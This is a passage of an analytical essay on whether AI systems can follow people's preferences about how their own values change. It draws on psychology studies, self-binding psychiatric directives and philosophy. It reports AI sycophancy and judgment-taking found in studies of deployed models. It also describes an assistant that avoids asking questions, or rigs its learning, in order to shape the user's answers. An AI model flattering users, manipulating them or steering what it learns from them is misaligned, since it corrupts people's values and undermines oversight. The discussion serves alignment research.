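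Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the results cover only the 404 who completed at least three sessions. People who drop out of a repetitive survey are probably less consistent than those who stay, so the study may understate how much answers vary.

On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less consistent when the features conflicted more. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from their more common answer about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten. On the hardest pairs, participants departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by chance.

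Participants also reversed their choices more often if they considered many features, and slightly more often if they deliberated longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reversals are more than random noise, because they relate to how people were thinking. The link between reversals and difficulty is weak support for this, since someone nearly indifferent between two patients will find the pair hard and reverse her choice at random.

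The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. A participant's models from two sessions were slightly less similar the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers also grouped participants by how stable their answers to the repeated pairs were and how stable their models were. The 147 people who were stable on both tended to rely more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features, and the importance they gave each one changed considerably between sessions. Another 55 gave inconsistent answers to the repeated pairs, but their models changed little.

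The remaining 49 people gave steady answers while the estimated weights behind those answers shifted. Some of that shift must come from estimating eight weights from only 60 choices. But the result suggests that a person can keep giving the same answer while the balance of reasons behind it changes. Alice might keep saying that she doesn't want anyone to soothe her worries away, while caring about it less each month.

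Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both counts than for people who were steady on both. A model based on GPT-2, an early language model, and fine-tuned on everyone's choices did worse overall, and its gap between the two groups was 5 points. For the unsteady group, a model trained on a single session usually became less accurate as people answered more questions, so an AI that learned their preferences once would start to go out of date within days.

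An AI should follow some of these changes and ignore others, but the choices alone don't show which. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, in which case their earlier, more careful answers would be the better guide. Or they may have worked out what they thought by making the choices, in which case their later answers would be better. Keswani and colleagues therefore call for richer evidence about why people change. Participants' own views of the change would be one example. Those who finished all five sessions described how they had made their decisions, but the study did not ask whether they would want an AI to follow their later judgments, so it did not measure preferences about value change. It also lasted only days, and the participants were lay people deciding about imaginary patients.

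### What people expect and what they want

Over longer periods, people seem to expect less change than they go through. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied the personalities, values and tastes of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Participants reported how much they had changed over the past ten years or predicted how much they would change over the next ten. Young, middle-aged and older people all reported a good deal of past change but expected relatively little in the future. In one of the studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

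A comparison of this kind doesn't settle whether people underestimate future change or exaggerate past change. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that participants aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the previous ten years and expected no further change in either trait. An analysis of many earlier studies had found a similar pattern in how people actually develop. Openness rises until adolescence and then levels off, while the sociable side of extraversion rises until adolescence and declines only late in life. So part of the illusion may be a reasonable guess about how people of one's own age usually develop. But the average can stay flat while individuals change in opposite directions, so someone who expects no change may be wrong about herself even if her guess is accurate for her age group.

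Vanity is another possible explanation. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* suggests that British people, at least, may like to believe they have improved greatly and are now at their best, with little room left to improve. Someone who believed this would be inclined to ask an AI to protect her present values.

If people do underestimate how much they will change, they will give worse instructions about change. Alice may give a careless answer in January because she doesn't believe the question will ever matter. Or she may bind herself too tightly because she expects her current values to last, just as people overpay for the concert because they expect their tastes to last. However, she could misjudge how much she will change and still hold a steady view of which influences she would accept.

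*Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?* (Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 13,278 students in 55 countries and Hong Kong. About 60% said they were currently trying to change their personality, most often to become more emotionally stable, with rates ranging from about 82% in Thailand to about 21% in Kenya. The students answered only once, so the survey can't show whether they would have named the same goal a year later. *Volitional Personality Trait Change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) followed people for 16 weeks in each of two studies. Those who began by wanting more of a trait, such as extraversion, tended to report gains in it. That suggests the wish lasted long enough to have an effect, although people who want to be more outgoing may also be quicker to notice signs that they are.

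People are more reluctant to change some parts of themselves than others. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked healthy young people about drugs that would improve various abilities. Participants were much less willing to take drugs for traits they saw as fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than for traits such as memory. The difference disappeared when an advertisement described the drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it. An AI would probably need to know about this kind of preference, but if a change in wording can remove it, a person's first answer may not reliably predict what they will say a year later.

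### Instructions to ignore one's later refusal

People with bipolar disorder face a version of Alice's problem with much more at stake. During an episode of mania or depression, someone may refuse treatment that she would want when well. In a *self-binding directive*, she states in advance which of these preferences should take priority, instructing clinicians to treat her in a future crisis even if she refuses at the time. These documents are also known as Ulysses contracts, after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be let go.

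In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK asked the 20,134 people on its mailing list, in a survey, whether a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, report that of the 932 respondents with a bipolar diagnosis, 77% thought this a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against. The question opened with the statement that some people think it is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Fewer than 6% of those contacted completed the survey.

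*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower figure, 69%, for what appears to be the same survey. The lower figure may reflect a stricter measure. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), which first reported the survey, also reported how many people both favoured self-binding and would draw up the plan with a doctor.

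Gergel and colleagues analysed the reasons that 565 respondents wrote in their own words. Of the 463 supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking and decisions. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment in time (13%) or having greater control over their lives (8%), though one who already had such an arrangement wrote that it "gives back the power to me". Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been hospitalised involuntarily (36% against 25%). This is some evidence that people who have had a refusal overruled do not generally turn against the idea, though only 65 opponents gave reasons.

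One respondent, who becomes suicidal during episodes, described being "convinced they are my true desires" each time and deeply grateful afterwards not to have acted on them. During an episode, this person's desires change along with their view of which desires to trust, and recovery restores both. The preference recorded in such a directive is therefore stable only in the sense that it returns after each episode.

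That is still enough to make the directive useful, because the writer has usually been through the cycle before. Hindley and colleagues cite a median of one episode every two and a half to three years. They contrast bipolar disorder with dementia, where someone writing instructions has never experienced the condition and is unlikely to recover from it. The contented Alice is closer to the dementia case, because she has never before been soothed out of caring about her health and her old concern may not return.

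Of the 65 respondents who rejected self-binding and gave reasons, 26 argued that what a person thinks in a crisis is also valid. One enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected that a psychiatrist would still press for treatment. This person thinks mania is worth having both when well and when manic, so a directive that assumed otherwise would misrepresent their view in both states. Others feared that their directive would go out of date because they might change their minds while well and forget to rewrite it.

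The Netherlands has had legal provisions for self-binding directives since 2008. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven service users who had one, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Two of the seven had had theirs for 12 and 13 years. The interviewees didn't raise the objection, common among ethicists, that directives leave no room for a change of mind. But service users had to have a directive to take part, so the study would have missed anyone who had regretted one and given it up. Interviewees did worry that people don't review their directives often enough. One woman said every episode taught her something she could add to the document, such as which medicines suited her. Such additions revise her first-order preferences but leave her decision to bind herself intact.

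Neither the British nor the Dutch researchers measured how often people revise or regret self-binding directives. Very few people complete one, even in the Netherlands, so there are few to study, and the 2023 systematic review *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* still called for pilot projects. The closest available figures come from related practices.

Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, review studies of crisis plans in general, which do not necessarily ask anyone to overrule a refusal. In a British trial, 90% of the 44 people interviewed soon after making a plan would recommend it to others, and 82% of the 50 interviewed at 15 months still would. Over the same period, the share who felt more in control of their illness fell from 71% to 56%. Willingness to recommend a plan fell less than the sense of control, which is a reason to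 suspect that a preference can persist while weakening. Scholten and colleagues suggest that the decline may reflect clinicians' failure to consult or follow the plans. Satisfaction with the plans' contents seems lower. Hindley and colleagues found that 45% of the 337 people in the Bipolar UK survey who had made some kind of advance decision were satisfied with the contents.

*Advance Directives of German People with Parkinson's Disease Are Unspecific* reports that 20 patients, or 24.4% of those who had written directives about their medical care, had changed the first version, on average 6.8 years after writing it. Eight did so because of new experiences, worsening illness or a change in their wishes, and four to comply with new laws. The other three-quarters may have been content with what they wrote, or may not have looked at it since.

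Researchers have asked people who received psychiatric treatment against their will what they later thought of it. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports that 62.6% of the 1,353 patients interviewed in ten European countries approved of their admission three months afterwards. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that between 33% and 81% of patients, depending on the study, later thought their admission justified or the treatment beneficial. These patients had not necessarily asked for treatment in advance, and people who had would presumably approve more often. Still, a clinician or an AI that overrides someone's refusal can't assume that the person will later approve.

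### When the earlier and later self disagree

A patient who recovers can tell her doctors whether they did the right thing, but in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case with no recovery. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

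Normally, a person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably feel that the middle-aged man can't release her, because she made the promise to the young man, who is no longer there to ask. An AI holding Alice's January instruction is in a similar position. Under the initial-reward objective it would follow the young man's wishes, and under the final-reward objective it would follow the older man's, but neither objective includes a justification for preferring one over the other.

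The nobleman stated his preference about value change very clearly, but that doesn't settle the matter. His older self presumably has an equally definite preference that people act on his mature judgment and not on promises he extracted at twenty-five. Each self may hold his view steadily for decades.

The case for the young man also depends on why his mind changed. If he grew used to comfort, that is the change he feared. But if he found that dividing the estates would leave the peasants hungry, his youthful concern for them would itself be a reason to revoke the document. His instruction covered any change of mind, so it would bind his wife in both cases. Alice's January instruction is better in this respect because it says which causes of change she accepts. If new medical evidence changed her mind, her new preference would not conflict with that instruction.

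The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes up the general problem of how to choose when one's values will change. He compares a person's past, present and future selves to the members of a group who must reach a decision together. Each self scores the options by its own values, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average,

V(option) = Σ αᵢ uᵢ(option),

where uᵢ is the score that self i gives and αᵢ is the weight that self receives.

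Nearly everything then depends on the weights. Pettigrew argues that past selves can have a claim to some weight, because the present self may be enjoying the results of their sacrifices. If Alice spent a hard year on her diet and is healthier as a result, her earlier wish to continue would count for something even after she lost interest. As for future selves, Parfit held that a person may care less about one to whom she is less closely connected through memories, intentions and character. Arif Ahmed objected that this discounting can leave her open to exploitation through a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that together make her worse off. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't by itself make her irrational.

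For an assistant, the harder question is whose weights to use. Suppose January Alice scores keeping to the diet at 10 and dropping it at 0, and June Alice scores them the other way round. If each gives her own scores a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2, January Alice favors keeping to the diet by 8 to 2 and June Alice favors dropping it by 8 to 2, so they still disagree after taking each other into account. If both instead gave January Alice's scores a weight of 0.6 and June Alice's 0.4, both would favor keeping to the diet by 6 to 4, although June Alice would still prefer to drop it going by her own scores alone.

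For the proposal to work, stability would have to mean roughly that second situation. The two Alices can want different things, provided they agree on how much each one's preferences count. Many supporters of self-binding directives seem to be in this position whenever they are well. The nobleman and his older self do not agree on this, and asking either of them more questions would not bring them to agree.

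Armstrong's option of averaging a person's preferences over a period works well if they vary at random. If someone gives her settled answer 80% of the time, about as often as participants did on the hardest kidney pairs, the majority of five independent answers would match it about 94% of the time.

Averaging handles a lasting change less well. Suppose the weight Alice gives to her health falls steadily from 8 in January to 2 in December. The average over the year is 5, three points above what she gives it now. An average over only the last week is close to 2, but may reflect a bad week rather than a lasting change.

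No single averaging period suits every kind of change, and a person's own view of the change may be the best guide to choosing one. Alice may see her cravings as passing moods that leave her the same person, which would give her reason to accept an average of her preferences over several months. The nobleman said that he would no longer exist without his ideals, so at twenty-five he would want the average to stop before they faded, and at fifty he would want it to start afterwards.

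## Whether meta-preferences can themselves be corrupted

If comfort wore away the ideals of Parfit's nobleman, it would probably also wear away his wish to be held to them, and only his wife would be left to object.

An AI could change both a person's values and her preferences about how those values change. If an assistant's soothing makes Alice care less about her health, it may also lead her, over the same months, to approve of being soothed. If it then asks whether she minds, she will say no, but her answer won't show that it was right to start. Ordinary drift can also change both, but nobody gains from where she ends up.

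*Value corruption* is a change in someone's values that happens in a way that undermines the case for serving the new values. People disagree about which changes qualify. Alice's meta-preferences, her views about how her values should change, can settle which changes count as corruption for her only if the corrupting influence hasn't changed them too, or if the AI can tell when it has.

### Approval before and after

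One way to look for corruption is to compare what a person thought of a change beforehand with what she thinks of it afterwards. She may approve or disapprove at each point, which gives four possible combinations.

| | Later self approves | Later self rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier self approves** | A smoker takes a drug to stop his cravings and is glad he did | Derek wants a push into poetry, gets it and hates being a poet |
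| **Earlier self rejects** | Alice would have been horrified to stop caring about her health, and is now content | A patient gets addicted to painkillers, which she had dreaded and now hates |

If a person approves of a change in their values both before and after it happens, an AI has about as much permission to make that change as it can get, but that permission is only as good as the earlier approval. The citizens of *Brave New World* approve at every point in their lives because the state has conditioned them since infancy.

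An AI should usually avoid causing a change that a person rejects both before and after it happens, but there may be exceptions. Suppose a believer who dreads losing her faith reads a careful history of her scriptures, loses it, and goes on wishing she could believe. An AI that hid the book from her would arguably have treated her worse than one that let her read it.

If Derek approved earlier and objects later, the AI was acting on permission from someone who has since changed his mind. That is bad for Derek, but he can still complain, and an assistant that checks on him will find out that he objects.

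The remaining combination, in which a person opposes a change beforehand and is grateful for it afterward, is the hard one. Suppose a woman despises a religious group but visits one of its retreats to bring her brother home. The group keeps her awake, cuts her off from her friends and showers her with affection until she joins. Beforehand she would have called this one of the worst things that could happen to her, and now she is grateful for it. A second woman grew up in a closed sect. She believes doubt is a sin and has asked her family to keep outsiders' books away from her. Her cousin leaves one in her room anyway. She reads it, argues with herself for a year, leaves the sect and is grateful to her cousin.

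Most people would say that the group brainwashed the first woman and that the second one escaped. But both women rejected the change beforehand and approve of it now. An AI that sides with the earlier self would protect the first woman but keep the second in the sect, while one that sides with the later self would help the second woman but leave the first to the group. A rule based only on a person's attitudes before and after the change cannot treat the women differently, because their attitudes are the same.

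More detailed meta-preferences help somewhat. Both women would probably have said beforehand that nobody should deceive them into changing their minds. The group may have lied to the first woman, and the cousin didn't lie to the second. But the second woman believed that outsiders' books were full of lies, so by her own rule the cousin did wrong. An AI could disagree only by judging for itself whether the book was accurate. It could also consider whether each woman had slept, could leave, and could talk to people who disagreed. But the second woman thought that talking to outsiders corrupted people, so she would have rejected that last test, and an AI that applied it would be using a standard somebody else had chosen for her.

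### Appealing to a higher level

One reply is that if an influence changes a woman's meta-preferences as well as her values, the AI could ask what she wants to happen to her meta-preferences. She might, for instance, have a third-order preference that nobody change her standards for judging influence without telling her.

An influence that changes a person's meta-preferences can also change their third-level preferences, which are about those meta-preferences. If an AI turns to fourth-level preferences, it faces the same problem. People have few definite preferences beyond the second or third level, so the AI would soon have nothing left to consult. At that point, Armstrong's synthesis uses the designers' standard procedure.

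The regress would do no harm if some high level of preference stayed the same through the change, because the AI could use that level to judge everything below it. Some preferences probably are this durable. Both before and after leaving the sect, the woman would say that she wants to hold the values she would reach by thinking clearly and freely. But as a member she thinks that clear thinking means resisting temptation, and after leaving she thinks it means reading widely. She can keep this preference because it is vague enough to let her change her mind about everything it was meant to settle.

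That an influence could reach every level of preference doesn't mean it usually does, which limits the force of this objection to the proposal. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but still disapproves of the craving, and people with bipolar disorder who sign self-binding directives regain their judgment when their moods recover. How often an influence changes both a value and the person's objection to it is an empirical question that experiments have come close to testing but haven't quite tested.

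### Defending a view one did not hold

In *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that someone has switched their answer and go on to give reasons for the new one as if it were their own. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to mark on a paper survey how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and controversies in the news. A trick with the paper then reversed the wording of two statements, so that the participant's own mark expressed the opposite opinion. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the position they had just rejected.

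Hall, Strandberg and colleagues repeated this during a Swedish general election (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They secretly altered people's survey answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that each survey placed the person in the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the overall score as their own. By the end, as many as 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, while polls had found at most 10% open to it.

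*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, in which the researchers altered participants' answers. In the first experiment, participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, their opinions still leaned towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among those the researchers had asked to argue for the altered answer.

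These experiments measured people's attitudes to moral and political questions, which are first-order values or close to them, and their beliefs about what they had said earlier. None asked participants how they would want their opinions to change, and most people would presumably object to having them changed by a conjuring trick. The results matter here because an AI would learn someone's meta-preferences by asking for them, and the answers could be altered in a similar way. In the moral graph study, for example, the Christian participant approved a values card that left out her main condition. If an AI summarised someone's views slightly wrongly and then invited her to elaborate, she might come to believe the mistaken version.

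People also miss influence while they are writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned that way. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants noticed neither the bias in the suggestions nor its effect on them, and warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

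The opinions in these studies mix values with beliefs about facts, such as what social media does to people. The questions about awareness are closer to meta-preferences, since people can't object to an influence they haven't noticed. The results on warnings are more worrying, because someone who objects to biased suggestions and knows that her assistant makes them may still adopt the opinion they favor.

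### Flattery and delegated judgment

Those researchers built the bias in deliberately, but *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them, also occurs in ordinary products. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but in 51% of cases the models' responses described the poster as not in the wrong.

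Two experiments examined how this affects people. In the first, 804 participants read a quarrel and imagined being the person at fault. Each then read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the Reddit readers. On a seven-point scale, those who read the flattering response rated themselves about two points more in the right and about one and a half points less willing to apologise or make amends. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI over eight rounds. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, at about one point and half a point respectively.

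Participants in both experiments rated the flattering AI's responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Personality, demographics and attitudes to AI hardly changed these effects. A later version of the work, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*), reported three experiments with 2,405 participants and found that a single interaction could have such effects.

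Participants' ratings of who was right are moral judgments about one quarrel, so they are closer to beliefs than to lasting values, and willingness to apologise is an intention. Both experiments compared one AI with another, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the flattery and how much from the other model persuading people they had been at fault. The preference for the flattering model isn't a meta-preference either, because participants rated the responses without being told how the AI had affected them. Someone could like a conversation and still be appalled to learn it had made her less willing to apologise to her sister.

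In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the lead researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers checked the ratings against human labels on a separate set. The ratings covered three risks: that the assistant might distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over her value judgments to it, and that she was handing over decisions in which her values mattered.

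Severe cases of each risk were rare. The most common were severe cases of distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. That would still be about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In the severe cases involving value judgments, users repeatedly asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them. Claude answered with confident verdicts, calling partners toxic or narcissistic and telling users to leave. Users nearly always sought these verdicts and rarely disputed them. These cases show that people delegated moral judgments to an AI, but not that their own values changed.

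Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). They found no completed distortion of value judgments, but their method could detect it only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. They warn that someone can lose herself for years without noticing. The method would also miss anyone whose values had changed so thoroughly that she approved of the result, so of the four combinations in the table, it can find only those in which the later self objects.

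User ratings support the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-up was above average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and in those where the user had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average where there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, because those signs often included regret. This suggests that people's approval is a good guide to influence only when they have noticed and regretted it.

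Sharma and colleagues allow for another reading, that people robustly want to defer to an AI on some matters. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and a person who would still choose to defer after thinking it over has a meta-preference that an AI should presumably respect. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user has this meta-preference or merely enjoyed hearing that she was right. It also applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply.

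Developers may train on such signals, so the researchers also tested a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people would prefer and is used to score a system in training. They wrote 360 prompts likely to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgment, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as replies picked without the model. This result is less alarming than the raw ratings, but it means that this kind of training wouldn't correct the problem. A direct test of corruption would need to measure a meta-preference before and after exposure to an AI, and none of these studies did.

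### When people meet situations their values did not prepare them for

A well-designed assistant might avoid crude influences such as flattery, but Wei Dai worries that even an AI that sincerely tries to help could corrupt people's values.

Dai reasons by analogy with machine learning. An image classifier works well on images like those in its training data but can fail badly on unusual ones, especially ones designed to fool it. Human values also formed under a limited range of conditions, and he sees no reason to think they are immune to the same failure. Suppose someone discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Intuition offers little guidance on whether she may turn the game off, or whether it matters if she saves it first or if identical copies are running on other computers. Always refusing to turn such games off isn't safe either, because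 it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

A capable AI could put people in such positions constantly. It might give them power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them pleasures that one part of their minds can't resist. When a user asks for help with an ethical question, it might produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Even its attempts to find out what people most want could go wrong. An AI that searches widely for the option a person rates highest may find one that exploits a flaw in how she rates things, even though it is obeying her throughout. On this view, making an AI follow its principal's wishes isn't enough to make the two of them safe together, because the danger may come from the principal.

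One objection is that a person's values can't be mistaken in the way a classifier is when it calls a cat a dog. If she sincerely wants something in a strange new situation, that seems simply to be what she wants. Dai answers that values probably make sense only within a small region of possible situations and give more or less random results outside it, so it would be odd to treat those results as her real values and maximise them. Armstrong discounts answers about extreme situations for a similar reason.

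Another reply is that people can notice when an intuition conflicts with an argument, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that intuition and argument can check each other. But they can also fail in the same direction, as when people reason their way to a conclusion they already want, and he doubts that these checks would hold up against something much more persuasive than other people. We can only guess how small the safe region is, because the analogy with image classifiers provides no measurement.

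Deliberate manipulation adds a further problem. An AI can learn to change someone's values by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the target has adopted the new values or acts on them. An AI defending that person has no comparable measure of success, because nobody knows how to define the difference between manipulation and useful information. The openness that makes preferences about value change attractive also makes people easier to attack. Someone certain of her values can have her AI block every message that might change them, but a student who hopes that good arguments will change her mind has to let arguments in.

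Dai replies that the whole proposal faces a practical difficulty. An AI that had learned Alice's preferences about value change would know that she doesn't want anyone to corrupt her, but this may not be enough to protect her. When the AI faces a decision that it can't settle from what it already knows, it would have to ask her, and it may not know how to ask without influencing her answer. If it is very cautious, it will do little, and if it isn't cautious enough, it may corrupt her while trying hard not to.

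Dai has suggested one way round this. The AI would ultimately answer to idealised people living in a safe and supportive environment, and would learn from actual people only to work out what the idealised ones would want. If the actual people became corrupted, a capable enough AI could stop relying on them. But an AI that decided Alice's judgment was no longer sound would then be entitled to overrule her. Those who fear AI systems that resist correction would find that hard to accept.

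### Four defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to record a person's meta-preferences before the AI can affect them. Alice's January instruction is such a record. It can't drift, and if someone later misreports what she said, the text is there to check. But relying on the record alone is a form of lock-in, because it also protects views that deserve to change. If the sect member had left instructions with an AI before the book arrived, the AI would have removed the book.

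Many people have also already been exposed to AI systems. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. A designer who wanted to record these people's original meta-preferences would have to accept any effects that existing products had already had on those preferences.

The second defence is to remove the AI's reason to interfere. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains why an AI that learns its goals from people may want to influence what they teach it. The AI can predict the answers it will get and how well it will do under each, so it might choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask a leading question. It might also choose between formally similar versions of a moral dilemma that tend to draw different reactions, such as pulling a lever to divert a train and pushing someone in front of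 it.

The assistant might also avoid asking at all. Armstrong's example is an agent unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and the same arithmetic applies to Alice. Suppose her assistant thinks it equally likely that she would accept soothing and that she would insist on honest encouragement. It can supply three units of soothing or one of encouragement, and it predicts that if asked, she will insist on encouragement. Asking would therefore lead it to supply encouragement and score 1. If it soothes her without asking, its probabilities stay at one half and it expects to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask, even though it already predicts her answer.

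Armstrong's remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every candidate goal u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct).

The AI may learn from an answer, but it can't expect any of its actions to move its estimate in a particular direction. If it already knows that Alice would say no, it has to act as though she had said it. Armstrong then requires the equation to hold given any fact about the world, because otherwise the AI can gain by avoiding statements that mix facts with values, such as "the right option is whichever is harder".

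Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, develop this into two properties. A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI's actions can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the AI's actions can't alter, so that learning means discovering those facts.

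The weaker property, unriggability, isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays White or Black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the AI can't change which side it will play, but it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will choose to reverse the reward, since losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

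In a small simulation, Armstrong and colleagues had an agent learn its career from its parents. Money was worth 10 points to a banker, and a stethoscope was worth 1 point to a doctor. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary learning agent avoided them, stayed undecided and went for the money. It expected to score 4.9 but scored −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it. An agent with an uninfluenceable version of the same learning process went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

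The researchers show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI that must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it must instead maximise what someone would have written had the AI never been switched on. Alice's assistant could likewise aim for what she would have approved of in June if it had never spoken to her.

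This is the only one of the four defences that addresses the AI's motive, but it has several drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must rigorously settle many things in advance, including what counts as asking and what counts as an answer. That is hard to reconcile with the proposal's appeal, which was that Alice could keep telling the assistant what she thinks. The target also ignores anything she learns from the assistant, however sound. If the assistant correctly told Alice that she doesn't have a disease, an Alice who had never used it might still be anxious about that disease. Finally, the defence removes only the AI's reason to change its target. The AI could still alter her values as a side effect, which worries Dai, or as a means of reaching the target, as happened to Derek.

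The third defence is to use separate systems for asking and for acting. One AI helps Alice from day to day, and another, which gains nothing from any particular answer, asks what she thinks of the changes she has been through. This prevents the acting system from choosing the wording and timing of the questions. It does not undo the influence of Alice's months of conversation with that system. If those conversations have already persuaded her to approve of the changes, her answers will reflect that influence even when a neutral interviewer records them accurately.

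To ask useful questions, the second system would also have to read Alice's private conversations to learn what the first one did. The two systems also may not be independent. In the study of Claude conversations, the model that rated them was itself a version of Claude. That is a reasonable way to study a million conversations privately, but an interviewer that shares the assistant's blind spots might not ask about them.

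The last defence is to let an AI cause a change only if the person approves beforehand and will still approve afterwards. This would rule out the retreat, because the first woman would have refused, and the push into poetry, because Derek regrets it. The rule resembles ParetoUD but consults only the selves before and after a change, not every self the person could become. The AI must predict the later approval, and it will reject some harmless changes because it can't be sure the person would still approve.

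An AI could also satisfy the rule one small step at a time. Suppose a person's views lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and at every point she accepts a shift of one but would reject anything larger. Ten steps take her from 0 to 10, and her earlier and later selves consent to each step, though at 0 she would have rejected the whole change. To prevent this, the AI must compare each step with her starting point as well as her previous position. That requires a record of her views from the beginning, which brings back the drawbacks of the first defence.

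The rule also blocks the sect member's escape. This does less harm if the rule binds only the AI, because her cousin can still leave a book in her room. But the harm grows as the AI controls more of what she reads and whom she hears from. If the AI sorts her post, somebody has to decide whether delivering a book she has asked not to see counts as influencing her.

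## Whether meta-preferences are detailed enough to guide an AI

Even if Alice's preferences about her own value change were stable and nobody had tampered with them, her assistant would still have to work out what they imply for her next request.

Suppose Alice has a very plausible meta-preference, "I want to change my mind only for good reasons," and asks an AI assistant for a 100-word summary of a long news story about a plan to cap rents in her city. The story describes a tenant who will lose her flat without the cap, and an economist who expects the cap to discourage builders. Alice's preference rules out inventing a statistic, or leaving out the economist to win her support for the cap. But the tenant's situation and the economist's forecast are both reasons, and one of them has to come first. If the tenant's story moves Alice, she may feel that she has finally grasped what the policy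 is about, or that someone has played on her feelings. The assistant can't work out from her preference which it would be, and it can't avoid the choice, because any 100-word summary will omit most of the story.

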